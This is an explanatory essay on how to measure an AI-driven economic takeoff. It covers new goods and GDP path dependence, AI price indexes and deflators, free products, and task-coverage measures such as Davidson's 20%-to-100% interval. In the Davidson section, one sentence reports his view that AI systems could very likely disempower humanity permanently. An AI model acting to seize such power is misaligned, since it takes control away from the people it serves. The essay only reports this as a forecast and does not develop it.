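With a ceiling of 1 and θ equal to 2, the formula simplifies to c / (1 + c), so the path dependence is easy to calculate. Suppose food rises from 1 unit to 9. In one history, quartets go from 0 to 1 before food grows and fall back to 0 afterward. In the other, nobody invents them. The table shows chained real consumption with continuously updated prices.

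| | Food | Quartets | Utility | Real consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| After the invention of quartets | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| After food has grown | 9 | 1 | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| After quartets have vanished | 9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Same food growth, no quartets ever | 9 | 0 | 0.9 | 9 |

With quartets, people have a utility of 1.4, compared with 0.9 without them, yet real consumption is slightly lower, at 8.6 instead of 9. If the quartets are then taken away, people have the same goods as if quartets had never existed, but real consumption falls to 0.95. This is below its starting level, even though there is nine times as much food.

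This happens because quartets have a larger weight when they disappear than when they arrive. They take up at most half of all spending while food is scarce, but 74% once food is plentiful, because another unit of food is then worth little.

The same shift in spending lowers the growth rate. GDP grows at 5% before the invention. Afterward, its growth rate is a weighted average of 5% for food and 1% for quartets, with the weight on quartets rising over time. If θ is 2 and both goods are already plentiful, spending on food falls by about 4% a year relative to spending on quartets. If the two spending shares start out equal, growth is 3% at first and about 1.5% fifty years later, and it keeps falling toward 1%. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) uses the same example to show that GDP in a world that never invents quartets can eventually be higher, by any factor, than in a world that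 does.

People often complain that GDP leaves out housework or free software. Trammell treats these omissions as measurement errors that statisticians could in principle correct, for instance by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a product. In the quartet example, GDP growth is misleading even though the statisticians measure every price and quantity correctly.

However, correcting for realistic preferences would not necessarily make growth look faster. As incomes have risen, people in rich countries have moved their spending toward services whose production improves slowly. Baqaee and Burstein (2023), in *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks*, find that the Baumol effect is twice as important for their preferred measure of welfare if rising incomes or changing tastes, rather than changes in relative prices, caused such shifts. A forecaster therefore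 can't correct GDP by subtracting a simple bias in one direction.

### Full automation with growth of 1.5%

Trammell's 2025 example has no good that only humans can make. It has two goods, and utility is ln x₁ + x₂, so each extra unit of good 1 adds less utility than the last, while each extra unit of good 2 adds the same amount.

At first only good 1 exists, and its output grows 2% a year. When output reaches 1 unit per person, a technological advance automates production of everything people would ever have made without it. The advance also makes good 2 possible. The two goods cost the same, and at this point one more unit of either is worth the same to buyers.

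For the next fourteen years, productivity grows 30% a year for both goods, compounded continuously, which multiplies capacity by about 67. All the new capacity goes into good 2, because a second unit of good 1 would be worth less than a unit of good 2. People now have 1 unit of good 1 and about 66 of good 2.

Productivity then stops improving for good 2 and grows 100% a year for good 1. Every time the quantity of good 1 doubles, its marginal utility halves, and so does its relative price. Spending on it stays at 1/67 of the total. GDP growth is therefore:

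(1/67 × 100%) + (66/67 × 0%) ≈ 1.5% a year

Without good 2, GDP growth would have been 2%, then 30%, then 100%. The new good makes everyone much better off but leaves growth lower than before automation. If there were also a ceiling on the utility of good 1, growth would fall to zero, even if output of good 1 kept accelerating.

The example weakens the case for GDP as a yardstick less than the final figure suggests. Output first doubles every 2.3 years for fourteen years, which anyone looking at GDP would notice. But the new good does change how this history is classified. Output never doubles within a year, so Barnett's label would be "no takeoff". Without good 2, the fourteen years of 30% growth would lead up to a one-year doubling, which is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. The technology for making good 1 is equally good in both worlds, but people are better off in the one with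 good 2.

### Why new goods might grow slowly

Trammell concedes that these examples look rigged. Output of many recent inventions, such as semiconductors, grows much faster than output of old goods such as musical performances. But he sees two ways a wider range of goods could slow GDP growth.

New goods can slow growth by spreading research effort more thinly. Suppose a fixed number of researchers could raise output per worker by 5% a year if they all worked on one good. If they divide their time equally among n goods, and discoveries about one good don't help with the others, productivity grows only (5/n)% a year for each. With ten goods, growth is 0.5%, even though people may much prefer having ten goods to having one. New goods can also slow growth because companies often learn to make things cheaply by making a lot of them. A new product is expensive and sells in small numbers, so its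 makers may learn slowly at first.

Some growth theorists use the first mechanism, thin spreading, to explain why growth hasn't sped up even though the number of researchers has risen enormously. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell's best guess is that thin spreading is partly responsible, but that progress per researcher has fallen mostly because discoveries get harder as technology advances. He also found that nearly all the models built on thin spreading absurdly imply that an economy could produce unlimited GDP in almost no time by quickly cutting the number of products. These models are therefore not strong evidence for the mechanism, though it may be real.

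### A model in which every good becomes free

Trammell's most extreme model has no slow goods. The output of every good explodes, and GDP growth never changes.

This model has an infinite sequence of goods, each of which becomes free on a set date. A good that will become free in i years costs i dollars per unit, so its price falls to zero as that date approaches. Consuming x units of a good gives utility 1 − e^(−x), so no good can provide more than 1 unit of utility. People consume unlimited amounts of every good that is already free and divide a fixed budget of ¼ among the rest.

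Their best choice is to buy −ln i units of each good that will become free within a year and none of the others. Spending on a good is its quantity times its price, or −i ln i. Dividing by the budget gives a spending share of −4i ln i. Since i falls by 1 each year, the quantity of the good grows at a rate of −1/(i ln i). The good's contribution to GDP growth is its share times its growth rate:

(−4i ln i) × (−1 / (i ln i)) = 4

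The answer is the same for every good at every stage, so adding up over all goods between i = 0 and i = 1 gives total growth of 4, or 400% a year, forever.

By the time a good's output is growing fastest, people have nearly stopped spending money on it. For example, output of a good that will be free in four days grows at about 2,000% a year. Output of a good that will be free in about four months grows at only 270% a year, but people spend more than seven times as much on it, so the two contribute equally to GDP growth.

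The important result is that growth stays constant while every good in turn becomes unlimited. The 400% figure depends on how quickly goods become free. If they became free a hundred times more slowly, growth would be 4%.

Books already work a little like this. Anyone can open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like for free, so readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. Trammell tentatively suggests that something similar helps explain why growth in the richest economies has been so steady for so long. In *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, Horii (2025) also tries to explain steady GDP growth with new goods. In his theory, a constant number of new goods arrive each period, and the important changes are in their prices and quantities after they arrive.

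The model was designed to produce steady growth, so its doing so is weak evidence that actual growth would stay steady. It does show that steady GDP growth is compatible with explosive growth in every product. Trammell told Epoch AI that it would be "pretty weird" if this mechanism kept growth as low as it is today indefinitely. He finds it more plausible that measured growth might be unimpressive for a while as the world starts to look remarkably different.

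### Riedel's objection

Jess Riedel replied that the 2025 post's surprising result has little to do with automation or new products. In his view, it is the Baumol effect combined with a particular utility function.

To show this, Riedel kept the utility function but made good 2 available from the start. Productivity grows at rate r₁ for good 1 and at a much slower rate r₂ for good 2. At first people buy only good 1, because they want it more, and GDP grows at r₁. Eventually they have so much of good 1 that they begin to buy good 2. From then on, good 1's share of spending shrinks, and GDP growth falls from r₁ toward r₂, even though nobody has invented or automated anything.

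Automation might then multiply both productivity growth rates by some factor γ. Growth still ends up lower than it began if γr₂ is less than r₁. For example, if r₁ is 5% and r₂ is 0.2%, growth approaches 2% even with a tenfold acceleration.

Riedel concluded from this that the past should be a reasonable guide to how productivity gains from AI will affect GDP. People's preferences may well contain such turning points, but Riedel saw no particular reason for one to arrive just when AI does.

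Trammell agreed that his example was basically the Baumol effect, but he did not accept the conclusion. If automation only moved the economy faster along a path it would have followed anyway, he said, the past would be a good guide and growth would reliably rise a lot. But he argued that the technology that automates existing work will probably also make possible products that people would otherwise never make. The same technology would then cause both the automation and the change in what people buy. He added that at 30% growth the economy soon becomes hundreds of times larger, so the turning point could be very far from anything people buy today.

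Riedel asked what product would be impossible to make without full automation, even given unlimited time. The only example he could think of was human paintings of an otherwise fully automated economy. Trammell changed the post's title to mention new goods as well as automation. He then offered the model in which output of every good explodes, as a case where the result does not depend on output of one good growing slowly. They ended up disagreeing mainly about how plausible the effect is. Trammell himself said he would be surprised if new goods alone outweighed the boost to growth from automation, and that they could just as well add to it.

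Another commenter, Karthik Tadepalli, pointed to how much human labor new goods need, which economists could measure. New goods have historically needed a lot of it, which may be why they grow slowly at first. If the new goods that AI makes possible need mostly machines instead, he would not expect them to slow growth.

Riedel's argument is strongest for the early part of a takeoff. If average income rises tenfold, most people will be about as rich as some people already are, and economists can look at what those people buy. Nobody has data on what people would want if they were 700 times richer, as they would be after 25 years of 30% growth. New goods are therefore a weak reason to doubt that output will double the first few times, but a better reason to distrust forecasts of how fast it will grow decades later.

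### The case for explosive growth anyway

Trammell also takes seriously two arguments that full automation would make GDP growth extremely fast.

The simpler one starts with K robots that can make everything, including more robots. Each robot produces A robots' worth of output a year, so total output is A × K. If people use a share s of that output to build new robots, the number of robots grows at a rate of s × A a year. Output grows at the same rate even if technology never improves, and its growth speeds up if A rises.

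Some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, which Trammell considers a very loose lower limit on how large A could become for machines. There was no particular evolutionary pressure to maximize the number, and each egg must build a whole octopus by itself, whereas robots could divide the work across a long chain of specialized factories. However, the octopus figure counts offspring, most of which never grow up. Trammell acknowledges that octopuses can keep up this pace only while they have enough natural resources, a constraint that would eventually apply to machines too.

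Even with unlimited resources, the argument would show only how fast the number of machines can grow. Extending it to GDP requires assuming that people keep dividing their spending in the same proportions as they get richer. Trammell's examples show what can happen when those proportions change.

In the other argument, machines can do everything people do, but a hundred times faster. They could then produce in ten years the discoveries, products and social changes that people would have produced over the next thousand. If growth would otherwise have stayed at 3% a year for that thousand years, it would now be about 300%.

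Trammell finds this argument strong but not conclusive. Some technological steps have to happen one after another, and extra machines may not speed them up. In his discussion of growth models, he suggests that no research team, however large or brilliant, could double an assembly line's efficiency in five minutes. If so, growth would still rise without limit after full automation, but perhaps slowly. Machines might also change what gets invented, not only how soon, which would bring back the problem of new goods. Nobody knows whether growth would have continued at its present rate for a thousand years.

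### Trammell's odds

In the 2026 essay, Trammell gives numerical estimates for all this, which he stresses are rough. If everything is automated, he considers growth six or seven orders of magnitude above today's rate a natural central case, which is what the octopus figure implies once some output goes to consumption.

He is very uncertain about that figure. He gives a 50% chance that peak growth will be between ten times and a trillion times today's rate, which is 30% to 3 trillion percent a year if today's rate is 3%. By "peak" he means a rate that lasts long enough for the economy to grow about tenfold.

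That leaves a one in four chance, even with full automation, that growth never gets beyond ten times today's rate. Combined with his one in three chance that a good in fixed supply stops growth from getting that far, this gives:

1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2

Trammell's median forecast is that growth will peak at about ten times its current rate, which is roughly the 30% threshold for explosive growth. He expects AI and robots that can do essentially everything, but still thinks there is about an even chance that GDP growth will never exceed the threshold other forecasters use to recognize such a world.

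These odds come from one economist's judgment, and he says he is better at producing insights than at weighing them. His earlier estimates, on a slightly different question, were similar. In the 2025 interview, he thought growth would more likely than not reach ten times its current rate within fifty years, and he gave about even odds for anything far beyond that.

Trammell argues that if new goods slowed GDP growth, people would still have far more of everything they can make today, plus the new goods. He says it would be "absurd" to cite that outcome as evidence that bottlenecks had kept AI from radically changing the world.

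### A different index for each purpose

Trammell doubts that any general-purpose index exists to replace GDP, and proposes choosing an index for each purpose.

Trammell suggests using energy consumption to measure how fast civilization is using up the resources of the universe. Riedel also recommends measuring things like energy use and the number of colonized planets directly, if those are what people care about. Trammell keeps real GDP growth as a measure of how fast the world seems to be changing, since the order of events can affect how wild a change feels too.

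He and Jones propose measuring how well off people are with an index based on the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay to avoid a small risk of death, divided by the size of that risk. If workers will give up $1,370 a year to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the value is $13.7 million, the US Department of Transportation's latest figure.

A person who dies loses the utility of the rest of their life, W. The value of a statistical life is therefore W divided by m, the utility of one more dollar. This can be turned around to give W = value of a statistical life × m. Nobody can observe m, but interest rates give an idea of how it changes. If people could earn interest at a rate i and a dollar next year would be worth just as much to them as a dollar now, they would save more. Under standard assumptions, they save until m falls each year by i minus ρ, where ρ is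 the rate at which they discount the future. So:

growth of lifetime utility = growth of the value of a statistical life + ρ − i

From 1940 to 2024, the value of a statistical life in the United States grew an average of 6.0% a year, while ρ averaged 1% and i averaged 4.7%. Lifetime utility therefore grew 2.3% a year, or about sevenfold over the period. Other assumptions give a fivefold rise, while Trammell and Jones get only about a doubling when they apply a conventional utility formula to consumption. The index picks up new goods, better health and even political freedom, as long as they make people value their lives more. Trammell explains in *Utility Growth and the VSL* that the index requires no definition of inflation or real consumption, so it needs no price index.

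However, the index is too unreliable to measure a takeoff. Trammell and Jones find that lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940 if the right interest rate is four percentage points above the rate on US Treasury bills. Even their main series shows it falling by 0.5% a year since 1980, a period that includes the arrival of the internet and the smartphone. The data are also sparse, with one estimate per decade from 1940 to 1980 and the next in that series for 2024. An AI takeoff that lasted a few years could begin and end between two estimates.

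## How AI services are counted: quality, free products and intermediate use

New goods would distort GDP even with perfect data, and the data on AI services are far from perfect. A dollar spent on AI may add a dollar to GDP or nothing, depending on who spends it. The US consumer price index also does not explicitly adjust for improvements in software.

### Following a dollar

If a household pays $100 for a chatbot subscription, consumption and GDP both rise by $100. Now suppose a law firm buys the same subscription and uses it to draw up wills, which it sells to households for $1,000. The subscription is then an intermediate input, like the flour in a loaf of bread. Each company's contribution to GDP is its sales minus what it buys from other companies, so the AI company contributes $100 and the law firm $900. The total is $1,000, the same as if the firm had written the wills without AI.

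| Who spends $100, and on what | Treatment in the accounts | Direct effect on US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| A household subscribes to a US chatbot | Consumption | +$100 |
| A law firm subscribes to the same chatbot | Intermediate input | $0 |
| A customer abroad subscribes | Export | +$100 |
| A company builds a data center with US labor and materials | Investment | +$100 |
| A company fills the data center with imported chips | Investment, minus imports | $0 |
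| An AI company trains its own model | Investment in research or software, valued at cost | +$100 |

Imported chips add to world output but not to US GDP, because the country that makes them counts them as exports. A subscription sold to a foreign law firm adds to US GDP but not to world output. The accounts value a company's own research at cost, so a failed $100 million training run adds as much to GDP as a successful one at the same cost.

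Business use of AI affects GDP indirectly. If the law firm writes more wills, or charges less for each, statisticians record more real output of legal services. Highfill and Samuels, in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, find that US industries that use AI more charge lower prices, partly because they spend less on labor and materials. This correlation is little help in estimating the size of AI's effect, but it shows that the prices of ordinary products are the place to look for it.

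Even with a better price index for AI, the law firm's use of AI would add nothing to GDP. If statisticians decide that AI services have doubled in quality at an unchanged price, they record twice as much output from the AI company, but also twice as much AI used up by the law firm. The two corrections cancel, so measured productivity moves from the legal industry to the AI industry and total GDP stays the same. Quality adjustment of AI services can raise real GDP only when the buyer is a household, a government or a foreigner, or when the purchase counts as investment.

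Even investment is hard to track. A company that buys its own servers is investing, but one that rents the same computing from a cloud provider is buying a service. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as one of the main reasons the national accounts can mismeasure AI.

### AI as an island

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada staff paper, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) point out that national accounts spread AI over dozens of industry categories, including cloud computing, software publishing and professional services, and that most AI production cancels out of GDP as an intermediate input. To measure AI activity as a whole, they imagine all data centers and AI laboratories on a separate island that trades with the human economy. The island's GDP is the AI services it sells plus the models it builds for itself, minus the electricity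 and labor it imports.

They start with estimates of the electricity that US data centers use, work out how many hours of chip time it could power, and price those hours at market rental rates. They assume that half of the computing serves users and half goes into research and training, because hardly any data exist on the split. On these figures, US spending on AI computing grew 142% in 2025, to $219 billion, and the island's GDP was about $250 billion, similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines.

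Adjusted for quality, the island's GDP grew about 2,660% in the same year. In 2025 it reached $31 trillion in chained 2023 dollars. Chained figures for one part of the economy can't be compared with the total, even though this one is roughly the size of US GDP. The gap between 145% nominal growth and 2,660% real growth comes almost entirely from the price index, so the real growth figure depends on how the index handles quality.

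### Candles, light bulbs and language models

Quality adjustment means treating an improvement in a product as a fall in its price. *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996), by the economist William Nordhaus, is the classic demonstration of what can happen without it. Nordhaus estimated the price of light itself, whereas a conventional index tracks the prices of the candles, lamp oil and electricity that people buy to produce it. He needed data on how much light each device gives for its fuel, and collected some of it himself by burning sesame oil in a Roman lamp next to a light meter.

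His unit was 1,000 lumen-hours, a little over half an hour of light from an old 100-watt bulb. That much light cost about 40 cents in 1800 and about an eighth of a cent in 1992. A conventional price index for lighting would have risen three- to fivefold, so it would have overstated the change in the price of light by a factor of roughly 900 to 1,600, or about 3.6% a year for nearly two centuries.

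Most of what the conventional index missed happened when people switched devices, from candles to oil and gas lamps and then to electric bulbs. Statistical agencies usually compare matched models, which means they track the price of the same product from month to month. A new product enters the index only once it has two prices to compare. If it is much better than the old one but costs the same, a matched-model index shows no change.

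Hedonic regression is the usual alternative. It estimates statistically how price depends on a product's characteristics, and then asks how the price of a fixed set of characteristics has changed. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, applies it to the prices that AI companies post for text and code, using this equation:

log(price) = α + β × capability + δ

Here β measures how much more a more capable model costs, and δ, which varies by month, measures how high prices are for a given capability. Zhu estimates each model's capability as a single number from its scores on many benchmarks.

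Between January 2025 and July 2026, the average posted price rose by 0.07 a year in logarithms. But the models on sale became more capable, and at the estimated β that improvement was equivalent to a price fall of 0.58 a year. The quality-adjusted price therefore changed by 0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51 a year, a fall of about 40% (95% interval 10% to 59%). A matched-model index of the same market fell only 7% a year.

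Zhu's data show the same pattern Nordhaus found, but over months. Half of the total price decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini entered the data. Prices of models already on sale hardly changed in those months.

### What the statistical agencies do now

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) prices software in the consumer price index by matched models, without hedonic adjustment. *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation* (Barbarino, Diercks and Miran, 2026), a May 2026 Federal Reserve note by three of the bank's economists, examines the result. It gives the example of Microsoft Excel, which is a better product with a built-in language model. If Microsoft charges more for the new version, an index that ignores the improvement records the increase as inflation.

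Charles Schwab's *AI Buildout Adds to Fed's Inflation Concerns* reports that software prices in the index were 17% higher in June 2026 than a year earlier, the fastest rise on record. Some of that is surely a real increase, and the index covers much more than AI. Still, a statistician who used it to deflate spending on chatbots would conclude that people were getting less AI for their money.

Producer price statistics may be further along in adjusting for quality. According to Zhu, BLS researchers have tested hedonic models for cloud computing that measure quality by processor characteristics or the providers' own performance tests, but in 2023 they presented these models only as a possible future method. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has built an experimental price index for AI models, which shows quality-adjusted prices falling about 80% between March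 2023 and January 2025. Korinek and McKelvey note that statistical agencies are cautious about such adjustments and that even a fall of 20–30% a year counts as an outlier.

### The 13-fold estimate

Epoch AI finds a much faster decline than either kind of index. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked over three years the lowest cost of reaching a given score on each of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. The cost fell about 47% a quarter, which compounds to a roughly 13-fold drop each year.

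Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost about 0.04 cents, an even faster fall of 725-fold. The rate varies by subject, from 7–10-fold a year for games to 16–19-fold for mathematics. The cost of a newly reached score falls about 75-fold a year at first, but two years later the rate is about 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year for a given level of performance.

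Epoch's 13-fold fall, a decline of 92%, is much larger than Zhu's 40%, but the two figures measure different things. Epoch tracks the cheapest model that meets a fixed performance threshold. Zhu tracks all models on sale, including expensive ones that few people may use, and gives every listing equal weight. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, Zhu's quality-adjusted price fell about 7-fold over the year when each model counted equally and about 22-fold when models were weighted by use. The sample is small and comes from a single marketplace, but it suggests that buyers do move to the better deals and that an unweighted index may greatly understate how fast prices fall.

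### What the deflator does to GDP growth

Suppose AI services are 0.2% of final spending, people spend the same amount on them as last year, and nothing else in the economy changes. If the deflator ignores quality and shows constant prices, the quantity of AI services is unchanged and the contribution to growth is zero. If the deflator falls 13-fold, the quantity rises 13-fold. The contribution is the spending share times the logarithm of the growth factor:

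0.2% × ln 13 = 0.2% × 2.56 ≈ 0.51 percentage points

The same flat outlay produces quite different growth with each of the other price indexes.

| Price index for AI services | Yearly price change | Contribution to GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| US consumer price index for software, June 2026 | +17% | −0.03 points |
| No quality adjustment, constant prices | 0% | 0 |
| Zhu, matched models | −7% | +0.01 points |
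| Zhu, hedonic | −40% | +0.10 points |
| Roodman and Bye | −92% | +0.51 points |
| Korinek and McKelvey | −94% | +0.55 points |

BEA's Fisher index gives 1.3 points instead of 0.51 if the 13-fold fall counts as a single yearly step, and 0.55 in quarterly steps.

Half a point would be a lot for an economy that usually grows 2 or 3% a year, but it assumes that AI makes up 0.2% of US final spending, or about $60 billion. American households spend far less than that on AI. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, examined card payments by 174 million consumers and found that 2.9% were paying for a major AI service in April 2026, nearly all of them $30 a month or less. If the same is true of all 265 million or so American adults, they spend something like $3 billion a year, or 0.01% of GDP. At that share, even a 13-fold fall in price adds less than 0.03 points to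 growth. Including exports, government purchases and quality-adjusted investment in models would raise the figure, but most of the missing half point of growth has not happened yet.

Korinek and McKelvey calculate an upper bound of 4 percentage points of extra US growth in 2025. This assumes that quality improvements in AI pass directly into final output, even where businesses use AI as an input. However, a law firm whose AI has become 16 times better per dollar still sells about as many wills. Korinek and McKelvey don't claim that the improvements have passed through in this way, and they don't think mismeasured AI changes the headline figures much today.

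### Is a cheaper benchmark score a better deal?

Nordhaus could measure lighting in lumens because people who buy lamps mostly want light. AI has no comparable unit. Benchmark scores are a proxy, and Roodman and Bye acknowledge that they are imperfect. In another note, the Federal Reserve (2026) warns that a strong score does not necessarily mean a model can complete real tasks at work.

People may not want the AI abilities that have become cheaper. A subscriber who asks a chatbot for recipes gains little when answers to PhD-level physics questions become 725 times cheaper. Even someone who uses the extra ability would rarely have paid 13 times last year's price for it. A 13-fold deflator is right for a buyer who wants a fixed level of performance and buys more of it as the price falls. That description fits a company running millions of routine queries better than a household with a flat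 monthly subscription.

Training data may also contain the answers to benchmark tests. Zhu flagged six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the capability scale because their scores showed signs of this. Leaving those six out hardly changed the ranking of models (the correlation between the rankings was 0.998), but it cut the estimated price decline from 40% a year to 29%, with an interval that includes no decline. A price index depends on how much better one model is than another, which benchmarks measure much less reliably than which model is better.

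Buyers pay for finished work, and the bill includes more than tokens, the word fragments AI companies charge for. The length of answers to benchmark questions has grown by a factor of about 2.2 a year, so Korinek and McKelvey reduce a 35-fold yearly fall in the price per token to a 16-fold fall in the price of AI output. Zhu could not establish any quality-adjusted fall in the price per completed task. That result is weak evidence against Epoch's estimate because it relies on token counts from a single date and covers few of the cheapest models.

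A reader's comment on Roodman and Bye's article adds the cost of retries and of the person who signs off on the result. Suppose a contract review costs $10 in AI services and $90 in a lawyer's time. If the AI becomes 13 times cheaper, the total falls from $100 to about $91. The AI deflator may be accurate for AI services, but using it for legal work would greatly overstate the drop in price.

The index can also understate the gain to users. When a model first does something that no earlier model could do at any price, buyers can gain a lot, but an index that tracks prices at fixed levels of performance leaves that gain out. Korinek and McKelvey add each new performance level to their index only in the month after it appears. The 13-fold figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the gain to users, though it is probably much too high for a typical subscriber.

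### Free products and the GDP-B surveys

When people use AI without paying, there is no spending to deflate, so their use adds nothing directly to measured consumption. It can even reduce measured output. If someone who used to pay a tax preparer $200 gets the same help from a free chatbot, GDP no longer includes that $200.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and colleagues developed GDP-B (the B stands for benefits) to put a value on free products. In *GDP-B: Accounting for the Value of New and Free Goods in the Digital Economy* (2019), they asked people to choose between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month for a sum of money that varied from person to person. They enforced some of the choices, paying people who stayed off the site, to give participants a reason to answer honestly. The share who accept each offer gives a demand curve for a product with no price.

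The median American user wanted over $40 to give up Facebook for a month. Counting Facebook's benefits to users would have added an estimated 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to US growth. In a smaller experiment in the Netherlands, the median participant wanted about €536 to give up WhatsApp for a month but only about €7 to give up Instagram.

Collis and Brynjolfsson later applied the method to generative AI. In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), they report that American users would want an average of $98 to give it up for a month. With 82 million users, that is about $97 billion a year, or 0.3% of GDP. This is far more than people pay for AI, but it built up over a couple of years, so it would have added only a fraction of a percentage point to annual growth.

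How much money people say they would need to give up a chatbot depends on which alternatives they could still use. A person might want very little to give up ChatGPT if Gemini is still free, but a lot to give up all chatbots at once. Egan and colleagues find that consumers increasingly treat the main AI services as substitutes, so adding up separate valuations for each would give a meaningless total. People also find it hard to name a price for something they have never bought.

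In BEA's *Research Spotlight*, BEA researchers treat free content, including AI, as barter, in which people receive the content in exchange for their exposure to advertising or marketing. This fits the existing accounts more easily than GDP-B does, because it values the exchange rather than the user's benefit. It will therefore usually give a smaller figure than GDP-B when people would have paid much more than the content cost to provide.

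### Reorganization and the productivity J-curve

Companies that adopt AI have to redesign jobs, clean up data and retrain staff. This work is investment, since it costs money now and pays off later, but national accounts mostly record it as an ordinary running cost.

Suppose a company with 100 employees sells $10 million of services a year. For one year, ten of them stop serving customers to rebuild the company's operations around AI, and sales fall to $9 million. The next year all 100 serve customers, and sales reach $11 million. The statistics show output falling 10% and then rising 22%. If statisticians counted the reorganization as $1 million of investment, output would stay at $10 million and then rise 10%.

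Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Measured productivity growth is too low while companies build up these hidden assets and too high once they start to benefit from them. The researchers used stock market values to estimate how much hidden investment accompanies each dollar of recorded spending on technology. After counting the hidden investment that accompanies computer hardware and software, they found that the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figures showed.

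The correction matters for takeoff speed because uncorrected GDP understates early growth and overstates later growth, which would make an AI takeoff look more abrupt than it was. Someone applying Christiano's test could therefore miss a four-year doubling, but only if the unmeasured investment were very large compared with the whole economy.

### What better statistics could repair

Trammell counts free products, housework and infrequent price data among the "mere measurement issues" that better statistics could in principle correct. The same goes for hidden investment and for price indexes that overlook new models. For example, AI companies could report how much they sell to households and to businesses, and how they divide their computing between training and serving users. Statistical agencies could publish a separate account for AI beside the main one, as BEA does for the digital economy.

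Changing how AI services are counted could take a long time. Korinek and McKelvey point out that research and development was not counted as investment until decades after this was first proposed.

Better data would not settle how much a benchmark point is worth to a buyer, because that varies among buyers and changes as people find new uses for AI. Better data would not remove path dependence either. GDP counts business use of AI as zero by design, because it excludes intermediate inputs, so a forecaster who wants to track that use needs another measure.

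Korinek and McKelvey also warn that measured GDP growth could jump suddenly even if AI were improving no faster than before. So far, AI has mostly competed with earlier AI, and its falling price has kept its share of spending small. If AI becomes a close substitute for workers, its price may start to follow wages instead and fall much more slowly, or even rise. Growth in AI capacity, which had barely affected GDP, would then count almost in full.

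## Task coverage: how much of human work AI can do

Whether AI becomes a close substitute for workers depends on how many of their tasks it can do. Task coverage is the share of work tasks that AI can do or does, weighted by the tasks' economic value at a stated date. It can rise long before GDP does, and it includes the business use of AI that GDP leaves out. But tasks have no natural unit, and people use "can do" to mean several different things.

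### Davidson's 20%-to-100% measure

Tom Davidson set out the best-known task-based measure of takeoff speed in a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. It is the time between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate all of them. Davidson weights each task by its economic value in a fixed year, and has used both 2020 and 2022.

A cognitive task is any part of a job that the brain does or that someone could in principle do remotely. It includes nearly all office work and the mental part of a plumber's work. "Readily" means that organizations would profit from adapting their software and routines to the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" also requires enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. An AI lawyer that needs a whole data center to itself could perform legal work in Davidson's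 sense, but it could not automate the legal profession.

Davidson calls the interval's 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. A single success, such as self-driving cars, might reach 5%, while at 50% AI might already be transforming the world. World output is about $100 trillion a year and workers earn roughly half of it, so a fifth of their work is worth about $10 trillion a year. Davidson thinks that by the end of the interval, AI systems could very likely disempower humanity permanently.

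His median estimate for the length of the takeoff was three years, but he gave a 10% chance that it would last less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. He derived these figures from effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. His best guess was that training AI to do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training it to do 20% of them.

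The estimates are now mainly of historical interest. The same model put the median date for AI that can do every cognitive task at 2043, assuming that training it with 2020 software would take about 10³⁶ calculations. Davidson found that if training took only 10³¹ calculations, the chance of a takeoff in under a year would rise from about 25% to 40%, and the chance of one in under three years from 50% to 70%.

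Later forecasters have changed the milestones as well as the dates. The AI Futures Project, for example, measures takeoff from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, so its forecasts cover a different range of AI progress from Davidson's.

### Half of the work, or 9% of it

Suppose a company's work consists of ten tasks and it spends $10 on each. AI takes over five of them and cuts their cost by 90%, while the company keeps buying the same amount of everything.

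| | Spending before AI | Spending after AI |
|---|---|---|
| Five tasks that AI takes over | $50 | $5 |
| Five tasks that people still do | $50 | $50 |
| Total | $100 | $55 |
| Share of the five AI tasks | 50% | 9% |

Coverage is 50% at the old weights and 5/55, or 9%, at the new ones. If the company responded to the lower cost by buying ten times as much of the AI tasks, coverage would be 50% at both. The old weights are the right ones for measuring how much of people's former work AI has taken over. The new weights give AI's share of current spending, which falls here because the AI tasks became cheaper, just as a good loses weight in GDP when its price collapses.

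A researcher could also get zero if she draws up a new list every year of the tasks that companies pay people to do. The five automated tasks would drop off the list, leaving only tasks that AI has not yet automated.

Farming shows how much a measure of task coverage depends on which year's economy is used to weight the tasks. Most people worked in agriculture in 1700, and Davidson thinks technology may since have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did then. Yet farming is now only about 1% of US GDP, so farm machinery covers very little at today's weights. Davidson adds that AI might automate 20% of the tasks of 2020 in a similar way, gradually and with methods that would not get close to automating 100%.

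Fixing the weights at a past date, as Davidson does, keeps the measure consistent over time, but the task list becomes outdated. Computer repair, for example, did not exist in 1700. Similarly, AI could one day do every task on a list from 2020 while people earn their living from newer kinds of work.

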